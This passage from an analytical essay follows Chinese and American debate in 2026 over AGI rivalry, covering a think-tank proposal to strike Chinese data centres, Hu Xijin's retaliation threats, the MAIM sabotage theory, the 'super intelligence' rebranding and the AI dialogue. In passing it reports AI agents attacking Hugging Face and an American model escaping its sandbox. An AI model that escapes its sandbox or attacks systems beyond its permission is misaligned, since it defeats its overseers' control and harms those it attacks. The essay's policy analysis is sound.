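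Retellings also made the opposition to Stokes sound broader. Guancha quoted one critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. But in the OECD entry, the recommendation is "widely criticized as reckless".

Guancha did not report that Stokes doubted AGI would automatically bring dominance, or that he wanted a diplomatic channel with Beijing. It was working from the *South China Morning Post*, so some of these omissions may have started there. i-Media's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reported both points and the proposed exercise to readers in Taiwan. Its headline mentions only that the think tank had listed bombing as an option.

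Chinese specialists have better sources on CNAS than these headlines. In May 2025 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian works, circulated a digest of foreign research, CISS (2025), that summarised an earlier CNAS report on AI rivalry. The compiler attributed the recommendations to their American author, Bill Drexel, and added no criticism. A policy adviser who read a similar summary of Stokes's report would understand it much more accurately than someone who read about it on a military news page.

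### No ministry in the story

Guancha's article states in official-sounding language that China has always (中方一贯) favoured AI that serves people, wants humans to keep control of military AI and opposes turning technology into a weapon. These are familiar government positions, but the writer quotes no official and cites no statement about Stokes. Adding "China says" in translation would misrepresent the journalist's words as a diplomatic response.

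Hu Xijin, the former *Global Times* editor, quoted the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning in a 9 September column that also discussed CNAS, but she was responding to the American accusations about distillation, not to the report.

The ministry had responded to an American document on AI when it came from the government. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies alleged in their annual threat assessment, among other things, that China wanted to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. *Global Times*' *中方批驳美国《年度威胁评估》* (2025) reports that Guo Jiakun replied the next day, telling Washington not to see China through its own "hegemonic logic" (霸权逻辑), or to contain and suppress it (遏制打压) in the name of strategic competition. An official answer to Stokes would have given a private report some of the same importance, just as the two governments were preparing for talks on AI.

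### Peng Jiahao's objection

Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (上海人工智能研究院), told Kankan that the report reflected a current of thought in the United States. Peng said Americans were treating AGI as a weapon and trying to contain and prevent it as they would nuclear arms, but that the two are completely different. In Peng's view, AGI will be the foundation (底座) of almost all future technology, much as the internet is today, and nobody would call the internet a weapon. Peng concluded that the United States had become rather impatient (有些急躁) in its AI contest with China.

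Peng spoke as a technical expert, and nothing in the item suggests that the government approved the remarks. Kankan's headline also turned the mild diagnosis of impatience into a blunter claim that America is rattled (急了).

The objection does not fully apply to Stokes, who listed economic growth first and military power third, and whose nuclear comparison was about how policymakers should learn, not what AGI is. But it does apply to the idea of a preventive strike, which depends on separating a dangerous AGI project from ordinary technological development. If the same data centre trains a model for hospitals, factories and the army, destroying it would also be an attack on the civilian economy.

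Such a target could still be attacked. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iranian state media justified the attack on the one in Bahrain by saying that the data centre supported American military and intelligence operations. Because Iran was already fighting the United States, the case shows that governments will hit data centres in wartime, but it doesn't show that they would start a war to stop a technology.

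If AGI would be a foundation for nearly all technology, as Peng's comparison implies, it would be worth more to a rival than any single weapon. An American could therefore accept everything Peng said about its nature and still want to deny it to China.

The terminology may explain some of the difference between them. Guancha and Hu call AGI 人工通用智能, a less common term that follows the English word order. Kankan uses the usual term, 通用人工智能, which can also mean general-purpose AI. That broader sense fits the idea of an internet-like foundation for other technologies. Stokes was writing about AGI in the American sense.

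### Hu Xijin's threat

Hu replied on the evening of 4 September in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026). He said he was writing as a private citizen, a retired journalist with an online following, and that neither country's officials discuss such extreme showdowns in public.

Hu wanted Beijing to treat any strike on data centres in mainland China as a declaration of war and to retaliate without hesitation. The first targets would be American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. He thought China should also answer an attack on its soil with an attack on American soil. China could put a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile for a few hundred million yuan, which he considered affordable. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped this would happen before 2030, the date by which the Pentagon expected it to pass that number.

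Hu denied that he wanted war. He argued that Washington might attack if other means had failed to stop China from overtaking it, American forces could destroy the data centres, and American leaders believed that China would not strike back. His threats are meant to convince those leaders that it would.

Hu cited US military action in Venezuela and US pressure on Panama over the Chinese-linked ports at the canal as evidence that the United States would use force to protect its economic and technological hegemony. Neither country could retaliate against American cities, so the examples support his belief that weakness invites coercion but are little evidence of whether Washington would attack a nuclear power.

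The conventional missile is the riskiest part of Hu's plan. American commanders could not be sure before impact that an incoming intercontinental missile carried no nuclear warhead, so a response he meant to be limited could start a nuclear exchange. Hu does not discuss this problem, though he might answer that the danger makes the threat effective.

### Whom Stokes speaks for

On 4 September Hu described Stokes as representing an extreme circle willing to do anything for American hegemony. He added that Stokes had passed through the "revolving door" between government and think tanks and might go back. Five days later, in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026), he now wrote that Stokes's report reflected the deeper thoughts and impulses of the American strategic elite (战略精英群体), though he acknowledged that a think-tank report does not represent US policy.

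In the meantime, serving officials had spoken. On 8 September Bessent said that if China got ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Hu took this as proof of panic, though he mentions a suggestion that the remark was partly meant to win over Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. Three American security agencies published their distillation advisory the same day. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, announced that the United States would spy more widely on China and regarded private Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as legitimate targets.

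Hu's best argument rests on Ellis's announcement. Stokes had recommended preparing to steal Chinese AGI technology, and had noted that American intelligence had not been organised for such theft for decades. Within two weeks of the report's publication, Ellis, a senior intelligence official, described a move in that direction. There is no sign that Ellis took the idea from Stokes, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the report was close to official thinking about espionage.

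Hu then grouped Stokes, Bessent, the security agencies and the CIA together as "the American side" (美方) and said its threats were not just talk. His column thus treated an unofficial report as policy, despite the earlier disclaimer. By Hu's own account, the officials had talked about winning, copying and spying, but none had proposed bombing anything.

Hu says Washington wants perpetual technological hegemony (永续科技霸权) and an absolute lead in AI. His view fits the hegemony reading better than the decisive-advantage reading, although the word "perpetual" brings it close to the latter. He describes a country using every available means to stay ahead, not one that expects AGI to keep rivals from ever catching up.

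### The theory of sabotage

Other Americans had already made attacks on AI projects part of a general theory. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, so they will stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and power supplies.

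Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state that gained superintelligence first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Sabotaging such a project is much easier than defending it, because advanced AI needs large, visible data centres.
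3. Each state therefore expects rivals to wreck any attempt it makes to get far ahead.
4. Expecting this, it does not try.

Mutual assured destruction deters a state from using a weapon, whereas MAIM is supposed to deter it from building one. The attacker would strike before the target had harmed anybody, and would have to judge from outside how advanced the project was. Stokes raises this difficulty in practical terms by asking what intelligence would justify a strike.

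The theory is partly a forecast and partly advice. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same idea, argues that Washington "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and that it should expand its cyberattack capabilities. A Chinese reader could fairly read this advice as a threat.

Peng and Hu were arguing against Stokes, but their objections also apply to MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. Peng's objection implies that nobody could agree on which project was destabilising, since AGI and ordinary technological progress would use the same machines. Hu argues that the victim would not accept the damage and stop. MAIM can keep the peace only if a government whose data centres have just been attacked would rather lose them than start a larger war, and Hu wants Beijing to promise in advance that it would choose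 the larger war.

If American leaders believed such a promise, they would probably give up on bombing and consider covert sabotage more seriously. Hu offers much less to deter sabotage. His declaration of war is a response to a military strike, and Stokes thought a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If a training run kept failing for unexplained reasons, Beijing would have no obvious moment to fire a missile.

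### A threat that Hu and Peng did not make

MAIM applies to both countries. American models were some months ahead in September 2026, so by the theory's logic China had the stronger reason to consider sabotage. An American government project to reach superintelligence first would be the kind of bid that rivals are supposed to sabotage.

Hu lists American data centres among his targets, but only as punishment for an attack on China. Neither he nor Peng suggests that China should stop the United States from building AGI. Both use the older idea of deterrence, in which a country threatens retaliation to protect what it has.

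One explanation is that they do not think American AGI would be dangerous enough to justify a war. Another is that a Chinese commentator can safely call for retaliation but not for a first strike, which would contradict Beijing's claim to be the peaceful side. Two men's comments to the press don't show which explanation is right or what Chinese military planners have considered. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye had earlier used the military term "denial" for export controls and cancelled licences. A strike on a data centre would be denial in the original sense, so a reply from scholars like them would be more useful than Hu's.

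Hu hoped that a Chinese think tank would answer CNAS with equally pointed policy proposals. Americans would then have to judge how official those proposals were. Many Chinese institutes are closer to the state than CNAS is to the White House, so Americans would have more reason to suspect government approval than Hu had with Stokes, though they could still be wrong.

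## The "Super Intelligence" order and the autumn 2026 summit

While Hu Xijin was urging Beijing to build more warheads, Chinese and American officials were preparing to resume the government talks on AI that had begun in Geneva in 2024. Within a month, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. By then, Trump had also ordered the federal government to call AI "super intelligence" and put his intelligence director in charge of a new body to coordinate work on it. China's diplomats did not explain why he had done this, but the Chinese essayist Mei Yang offered a detailed explanation.

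### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In July, Trump reportedly expected to discuss AI with Xi again. Lin Jian of the Foreign Ministry responded on 24 July that China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to the business news site Yicai (*外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026).

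The first session took place in New York in September, just before Xi arrived for a state visit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it during their eighth round of trade talks, according to the financial site Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds that the Commerce Ministry planned to handle follow-up work through the same trade mechanism. The same officials were discussing AI risks and bargaining over tariffs, so a public quarrel about American motives in AI could have disrupted both talks.

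Xi visited from 23 to 25 September, as Caixin reported in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The two governments announced eight points of agreement, which the Shenzhen news site Sznews listed in *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026). Under the seventh, they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Before the May meeting, Xiao Qian had argued for better communication of this kind. Xiao wrote that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. For example, if the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected the US government, and an early warning from Washington could have helped.

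### A name that China "respects"

American officials used "super intelligence" instead of "AI" when they presented the results of the visit on 25 September. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and that the two leaders had agreed on the new term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

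China's Foreign Ministry described this differently the next day. Asked about the American wording, a spokesperson said China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as translated in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could use the latest developments to strengthen exchanges and seek consensus.

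In the Chinese text, which the Guangzhou news outlet Yangcheng Pai published as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), the key phrase is 尊重美方的提法 ("respect the US side's *tifa*"). A *tifa* (提法) is a way of putting something, and China can respect an American *tifa* without using it. Both the ministry's answer and the Chinese list of the eight points use the term 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Perhaps Xi told Trump that Americans could call the technology whatever they liked and the White House described this as agreement, but neither government has published the exchange.

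| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" | 人工智能, artificial intelligence |
| What the leaders decided about the name | They agreed on it | China "respects" the American formulation |
| The talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue |

Trump signed the order on 29 September, three days after the ministry's reply. He told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, policy documents, websites and public statements. The ministry's mild reply was therefore about the wording used at a press briefing, and it is not evidence of how Beijing reacted to the order.

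In federal usage, "super intelligence" now covers everything the government used to call AI, most of which is far from superintelligence in the usual sense. Chinese analysts therefore can't tell from the term alone how advanced a system an American document is describing. An agency that announces a "super intelligence" project may only be buying a chatbot. Foreigners have long had a similar difficulty with the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

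The Foreign Ministry was just as careful at its first regular briefing after the summit, on 28 September. A foreign reporter pointed out that China had always wanted broad, multilateral rules for AI, while the United States preferred narrow arrangements for safety and alerts. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position, since the new dialogue seemed to follow the American approach. Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian agency Sputnik. Guo thus kept both policies and did not discuss whose idea the dialogue had been.

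### Guardrails, brakes and open models

*Newsweek* published an interview with Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, on 30 September. He urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called the technology a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation", according to ChinaTechNews. He said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and avoid an arms race.

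"Brakes" goes further than Guo's reply to Amodei two weeks earlier, which took no position on a slowdown. But Xie did not explain what the brakes would be or who would apply them. Trump was an unlikely partner because, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

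Xie also promoted open models, a Chinese strength, in the interview. When an American model "escaped the sandbox" in July, he said, an open model from a Chinese company "came to the rescue". He concluded that openness does not create insecurity and that "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation are the real recipe for risk".

The July incident supports only part of that argument. It shows that defenders can use an open model in an emergency, but attackers can download the same model. Bessent argued the opposite in November, saying that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

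Xie's "iron curtain" implies that Washington might try to shut China out, which is close to the containment reading. But he presented this as something the United States could still avoid, and he did not say what its motive might be.

### Mei Yang's firewall

Mei Yang tried to explain American motives in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (梅阳, 2026) ("From 'Artificial Intelligence' to 'Super Intelligence'"). The commentary outlet *Greater Bay Area Review* (大湾区评论) published the essay on 15 October, and the portal Sina republished it. Its subtitle says the United States is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition (国家战略竞争工程).

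Mei notes that the order's term doesn't fit, since today's models are clearly short of superintelligence. Trump's officials apparently knew that the term needed refining, because agencies were to keep using the existing legal definition of AI while the president's science and technology adviser proposed a new one. Mei therefore treats the name as a political tool.

In Mei's account, the order solves a domestic problem. Trump and the large technology companies want more computing power and larger models, but Democrats and much of the public worry about jobs, privacy and loss of control. People living near data centres also worry about electricity supply and the cost of new infrastructure. If Americans come to see AI mainly as a danger, they may support rules that discourage investment.

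Mei argues that the new name works as a firewall (防火墙) against such rules. Existing models, AI agents and data centres would remain "artificial intelligence", which the country must develop quickly. The dangers of highly autonomous systems would come under "super intelligence", to be dealt with later. Regulators could then address future risks without accidentally harming (误伤) the existing industry.

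This explanation doesn't fit the order very well. The firewall needs separate names for the industry and the danger, but Trump told agencies to replace the industry's name with the one for the danger. Mei's own essay puts data centres on the "artificial intelligence" side, then reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had started calling them "Super Intelligence Factories". Bessent later used "SI" for both the technology that the American and Chinese governments were discussing and the technology that armed forces were using. The order itself did not create the division Mei describes, but the new legal definition still could.

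Mei also makes a simpler, more convincing argument that the White House wanted people to associate the technology with economic opportunity and national strength after years of talk about its risks. A grander name might help with that even if it doesn't distinguish one technology from another.

### Why the companies went along

On the day of the order, Trump invited the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to a "super intelligence" lunch. The companies quickly accepted the term. Mei says they did so because they wanted a larger market, less regulation, and the extra money and steadier support that a technology can expect when the government regards it as a national priority. In return, the government gained companies that would work towards its strategic goals. Mei calls the relationship symbiotic (共生) and contrasts it with earlier decades, when companies innovated and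 the government mostly provided research funding, patent law and a favourable market.

This part of the essay belongs to the domestic and commercial reading because it explains the policy partly by what the companies gain. Mei thinks the state has its own purpose and is drawing the companies into it, whereas the usual complaint is that companies have captured Washington.

The lunch and the new vocabulary are weak evidence of so close a bond, though. Nvidia needs government licences to sell advanced chips abroad, and other AI companies want government contracts. Using the president's preferred term takes them almost no effort, so they would probably have done it whether or not they shared his strategy. Mei's better evidence is that AI companies depend on government decisions about chips, electricity, land and military purchasing, whatever the technology is called.

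### A leading group in Washington

On 4 October the Trump administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, trade regulation, defence research and the offices that manage the government. Mei says the Force, unlike the new name, changes how the United States competes and not only how it describes the competition.

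Mei compares the Force to a Chinese "leading group" (领导小组). The Chinese government uses these groups for tasks that involve several ministries. A senior leader takes charge, and officials from those ministries work together on a shared goal. According to Mei, the United States usually starts with the departments, each with its own responsibilities, and relies on the White House to coordinate them. The Force starts with the task and then assigns work to the departments.

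Mei's comparison has a firmer basis than Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang's account of Stargate, because the Force is a government body that brings several agencies together. Mei also cites the American precedent of the Second World War and the Cold War, when Washington combined defence orders, university research and industry to develop semiconductors and aerospace, then left more to the market afterwards.

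The likeness is limited because a Chinese leading group works within a ruling party that can discipline officials in every ministry and has great influence over companies. An American president needs Congress to fund large programmes, and courts can overrule him. The coordinating body Mei describes is also far short of the merged, state-directed laboratory that Aschenbrenner imagined.

Mei uses the idea of "strategic awareness" (战略感知能力) to explain why the director of national intelligence leads the Force. In Mei's account, the intelligence agencies judge how the technology is changing and what foreign competitors are doing, the defence members handle security applications, and the trade regulators deal with industrial competition. A government that puts intelligence officials first presumably thinks it needs to know more about its rivals.

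That is a reasonable inference, and the CIA had announced in September that it would spy more on Chinese AI companies. But the appointment can be explained without China. Intelligence officials know how to protect secrets and investigate cyberattacks, and an American company had lost control of its agents in July. A president may also choose an official because he trusts him. The appointment alone doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

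### "Deny development, prevent risk"

The editor's introduction to Mei's essay sums up where relations are heading as 发展拒止、风险防止, or "deny development, prevent risk". Washington would try to stop China from advancing in AI while working with it on dangers that threaten both countries. The first half of the phrase is a containment reading, because 拒止 ("deny") is the military term that Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye had applied to export controls.

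Events in November were an early test of the forecast. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and hoped to advance the dialogue when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the following week. The Commerce Department issued its rule against remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, but Trump and Xi still met three days later.

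In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that "proper chip restrictions" would stay in place, and that competition had nothing to do with the military agreement.

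The United States denied China chips and discussed shared risks with it in the same week, as the forecast implied. But both policies were already visible in mid-October, so the forecast described existing policy well but predicted little. The denial was also incomplete, as Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence and Chinese companies had ordered few.

The dialogue produced less than its supporters had hoped. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month. There is no public sign that the two governments held a separate session. They may have counted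 the Shenzhen discussions as the second round, or postponed it until Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The military agreement had just as little detail. Neither side had explained how it would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Abiri pointed out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a start, but it would not require anyone to use them.

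### Rivals with the same accidents

Xiao Qian and a Tsinghua colleague, Sun Chenghao, had explained earlier in the year why a government might compete and cooperate at once. Xiao acknowledged the rivalry and accepted that no major power wants to fall behind, but argued that some dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, cross borders whoever is ahead. Xiao asked Washington not to treat every part of AI governance as "technological containment". The essay recommends channels for communicating about incidents, discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. All three subjects were on the two governments' agenda by November.

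Sun's essay helps explain why the Shenzhen agreement was so thin. In November 2024, Xi and Biden had agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun suggested extending that principle to other powerful strategic systems, and thought that Trump's wish to look like a "peace president" might make this easier. But Sun also warned that the two countries distrusted each other and would struggle to verify any limits, so on military matters they should build on agreed principles rather than rush into detailed talks. The Shenzhen agreement, which has no mechanisms for carrying it out, is roughly what Sun recommended, but it may not restrain anyone.

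Qi Haotian of Peking University makes a more general version of the argument in *超越二元论* (祁昊天, 2025) ("Beyond Dualism"). Qi sorts international relations in AI by how large a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Military uses and critical infrastructure carry high risks, while commercial services usually carry lower ones. Technical faults are easier to identify than long-term, indirect effects. Combining the two measures gives four kinds of relationship: regulation and prevention, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious separation. Two countries can have all four at once in different parts of AI. Qi adds that they may judge the same risk differently, in which case one will want to cooperate more than the other.

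That last point is the main reason to doubt that safety talks can be kept separate from the rivalry. Washington considers Chinese access to advanced chips a security risk, while Beijing considers the American restrictions an injury. Each may therefore suspect the other of using safety language to gain an advantage. The November rule did not stop the leaders from meeting, so the two tracks have survived one serious test. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts still expected the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington to strain the truce.

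### Why the diplomats said less

Chinese officials had practical reasons to avoid a quarrel in late September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders' meetings that year had extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Two more meetings were due before the end of the year. If a spokesperson had accused Trump of using a new name to mobilise the United States against China, it would have put some of this at risk.

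Diplomatic caution cannot be the whole explanation, because the same officials spoke much more sharply about other American measures. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), as China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). That same week, Guo accused Washington of economic coercion over the chip rule.

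The name did China no harm, but the chip rule and the supply-chain agreement could take business from its companies. Officials may save their complaints for measures that do damage. This explanation fits their public statements better than courtesy alone, but it is an inference, since no official has explained the choice. Officials may also have thought the name was a joke, or privately agreed with Mei that it announced a national project.

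The contrast between mild officials and suspicious scholars is also less sharp than it first appears. Xiao and Sun were about as conciliatory as the ambassador. Mei was not especially hostile either, and wrote that the new name did not mean the United States was ignoring AI's risks. Mei had also seen the signed order and the Force, which the Foreign Ministry had not when it gave its answer.

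## Whether Chinese officials and experts think AGI would decide the contest

China's diplomats stayed calm when Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", possibly because they doubt that superintelligence is close or that the first country to build it would win. A strategist who doubts either has little reason to fear an American attempt to build it first, but may still resent losing access to Nvidia's chips.

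Most of the evidence is about a slightly different question, whether China's government is itself pursuing AGI. A government can pursue AGI as a useful technology that several countries will eventually have. It can also consider AGI extremely dangerous without expecting it to give one country power over the rest.

### AGI in China's national documents

National policy texts rarely mention AGI, and the mentions are brief.

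| Date | Text | What it contains on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council AI plan | One passing reference, to mathematical models and theories |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | A call to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Nothing in the published summary |
| August 2025 | State Council "AI+" opinions | No direct reference |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A call to "explore" paths towards AGI |

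Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reviewed most of these texts in his newsletter essay *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026). He also translated part of the *People's Daily* article that sceptics cite to show that the Politburo meant only "general-purpose AI" in 2023. The passage supports their reading less than it seems to, because it equates general AI with "strong AI", which can draw inferences as a person does. However, its example is a system that combines text, images and speech to handle a new task. A good chatbot comes close to that, while "strong AI" usually means something much nearer to a human mind.

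At the April 2025 session, the Politburo heard a lecture on AI from Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University before Xi spoke. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Helen Toner of CSET noted that the official summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. She thought the choice of Zheng, an older specialist in computer vision, also suggested little interest in recent developments. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab interprets the choice differently, because Zheng has his own idea of AGI as machines that perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. The Politburo may therefore have heard about AGI in a form that foreign readers did not recognise.

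Another contributor to the forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, wrote that Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain "a decisive strategic advantage over China" and use it. No other specialist in these sources attributes this view to China's leaders so directly. Triolo may know this from people in Beijing, but he quotes no Chinese official. He presents Xi's call for independent chips and software as a response to this threat, but a leader who feared only containment would have made the same call.

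Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is fair if the passing reference in 2017 does not count. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Qian points out that the plan lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), so "general-purpose AI" is no longer a good translation of the term there. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near and will transform everything.

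The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, had already gone much further. Its autumn 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* presents AGI as a top national priority that the Party pursues alongside everyday uses of AI. The article is persuasive about local governments. Beijing's city government backed an AGI institute in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 that included exploring new paths to AGI, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025. The article is less persuasive about the national leadership because it treats industrial policy on general-purpose large models as AGI policy.

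The article also quotes Xi as urging the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI, but the Chinese phrase, 占领先机, refers to an early opportunity and contains no word for "decisive". Elsewhere, the article translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand". Someone who read only the first translation might think Xi had spoken of a decisive advantage.

### Is China racing?

In early 2025 ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. The believer cites Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi, for calling AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in *People's Daily*. The believer also cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years.

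The sceptic answers that the bank's money would also go to robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. When China's industry ministry invited AGI projects, it put them in the same funding round as the metaverse. It asked for data centres with only 1,024 processors, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The sceptic says that China had enough chips for several large clusters, but that nobody believed in AGI strongly enough to gather them in one place.

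ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially on government policy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* agreed and called the story of a race misleading. It reproduced part of an OpenAI letter to the White House as an American example of that story. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and robotics. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials intent on widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

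Chan gives three reasons for Beijing's lack of urgency. Chinese experts are unsure that current methods lead to AGI, they expect to catch up if America gets there first, and officials see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. "Nobody 'won' the internet," he writes. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany, by contrast, thinks the Party's leaders consider AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. The leaders could consider AI uniquely important and still think, as Chan does, that no country will win it outright.

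Only the expectation that China will catch up bears directly on whether AGI would decide the contest. Chan draws it from a conference at Tsinghua in early 2026, where Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once somebody has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, made a similar point about the internet and WeChat.

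Neither man was speaking for the government, and their examples may not carry over to AGI. Chinese carmakers could buy a foreign car and take it apart, but American companies keep their best models closed, and in 2026 Washington began trying to stop distillation. Catching up is also harder if the leader's AI is helping to build the next generation. Chinese developers now discuss that possibility openly. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

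### The companies and the state

The sceptics' case looked weaker after Chinese companies released Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in 2026. A later article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories were not working at the frontier, and blamed analysts who took Beijing's interest in everyday uses of AI to mean that China did not care about AGI. CSET had also warned against that conclusion.

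The correction is right about the laboratories, but Chan had never denied their ambitions. His essay quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, saying that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who expects AI to surpass human intelligence and keep improving itself. These ambitions don't show what the Politburo believes, and in April 2026 Chan told a congressional committee that AGI was still not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

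Qian's account of these companies and scientists explains how they could want AGI without fearing that America will win with it. Many American laboratories expect AI to write better AI software, which would favour whoever has the most chips. Many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence also requires a body, so that a machine can act in the world and learn from the results. If they are right, AGI will take longer to reach, and the United States has a smaller advantage because China can build and deploy more robots.

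Qian notes that this theory suits a country short of chips, just as the American one suits a country with plenty. That is a reason to be careful about treating Chinese confidence as a considered judgement of the American threat, though it doesn't make either theory wrong.

She also shows why counting mentions of AGI can mislead. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, the usual American name for AI that improves AI.

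### Loss of control

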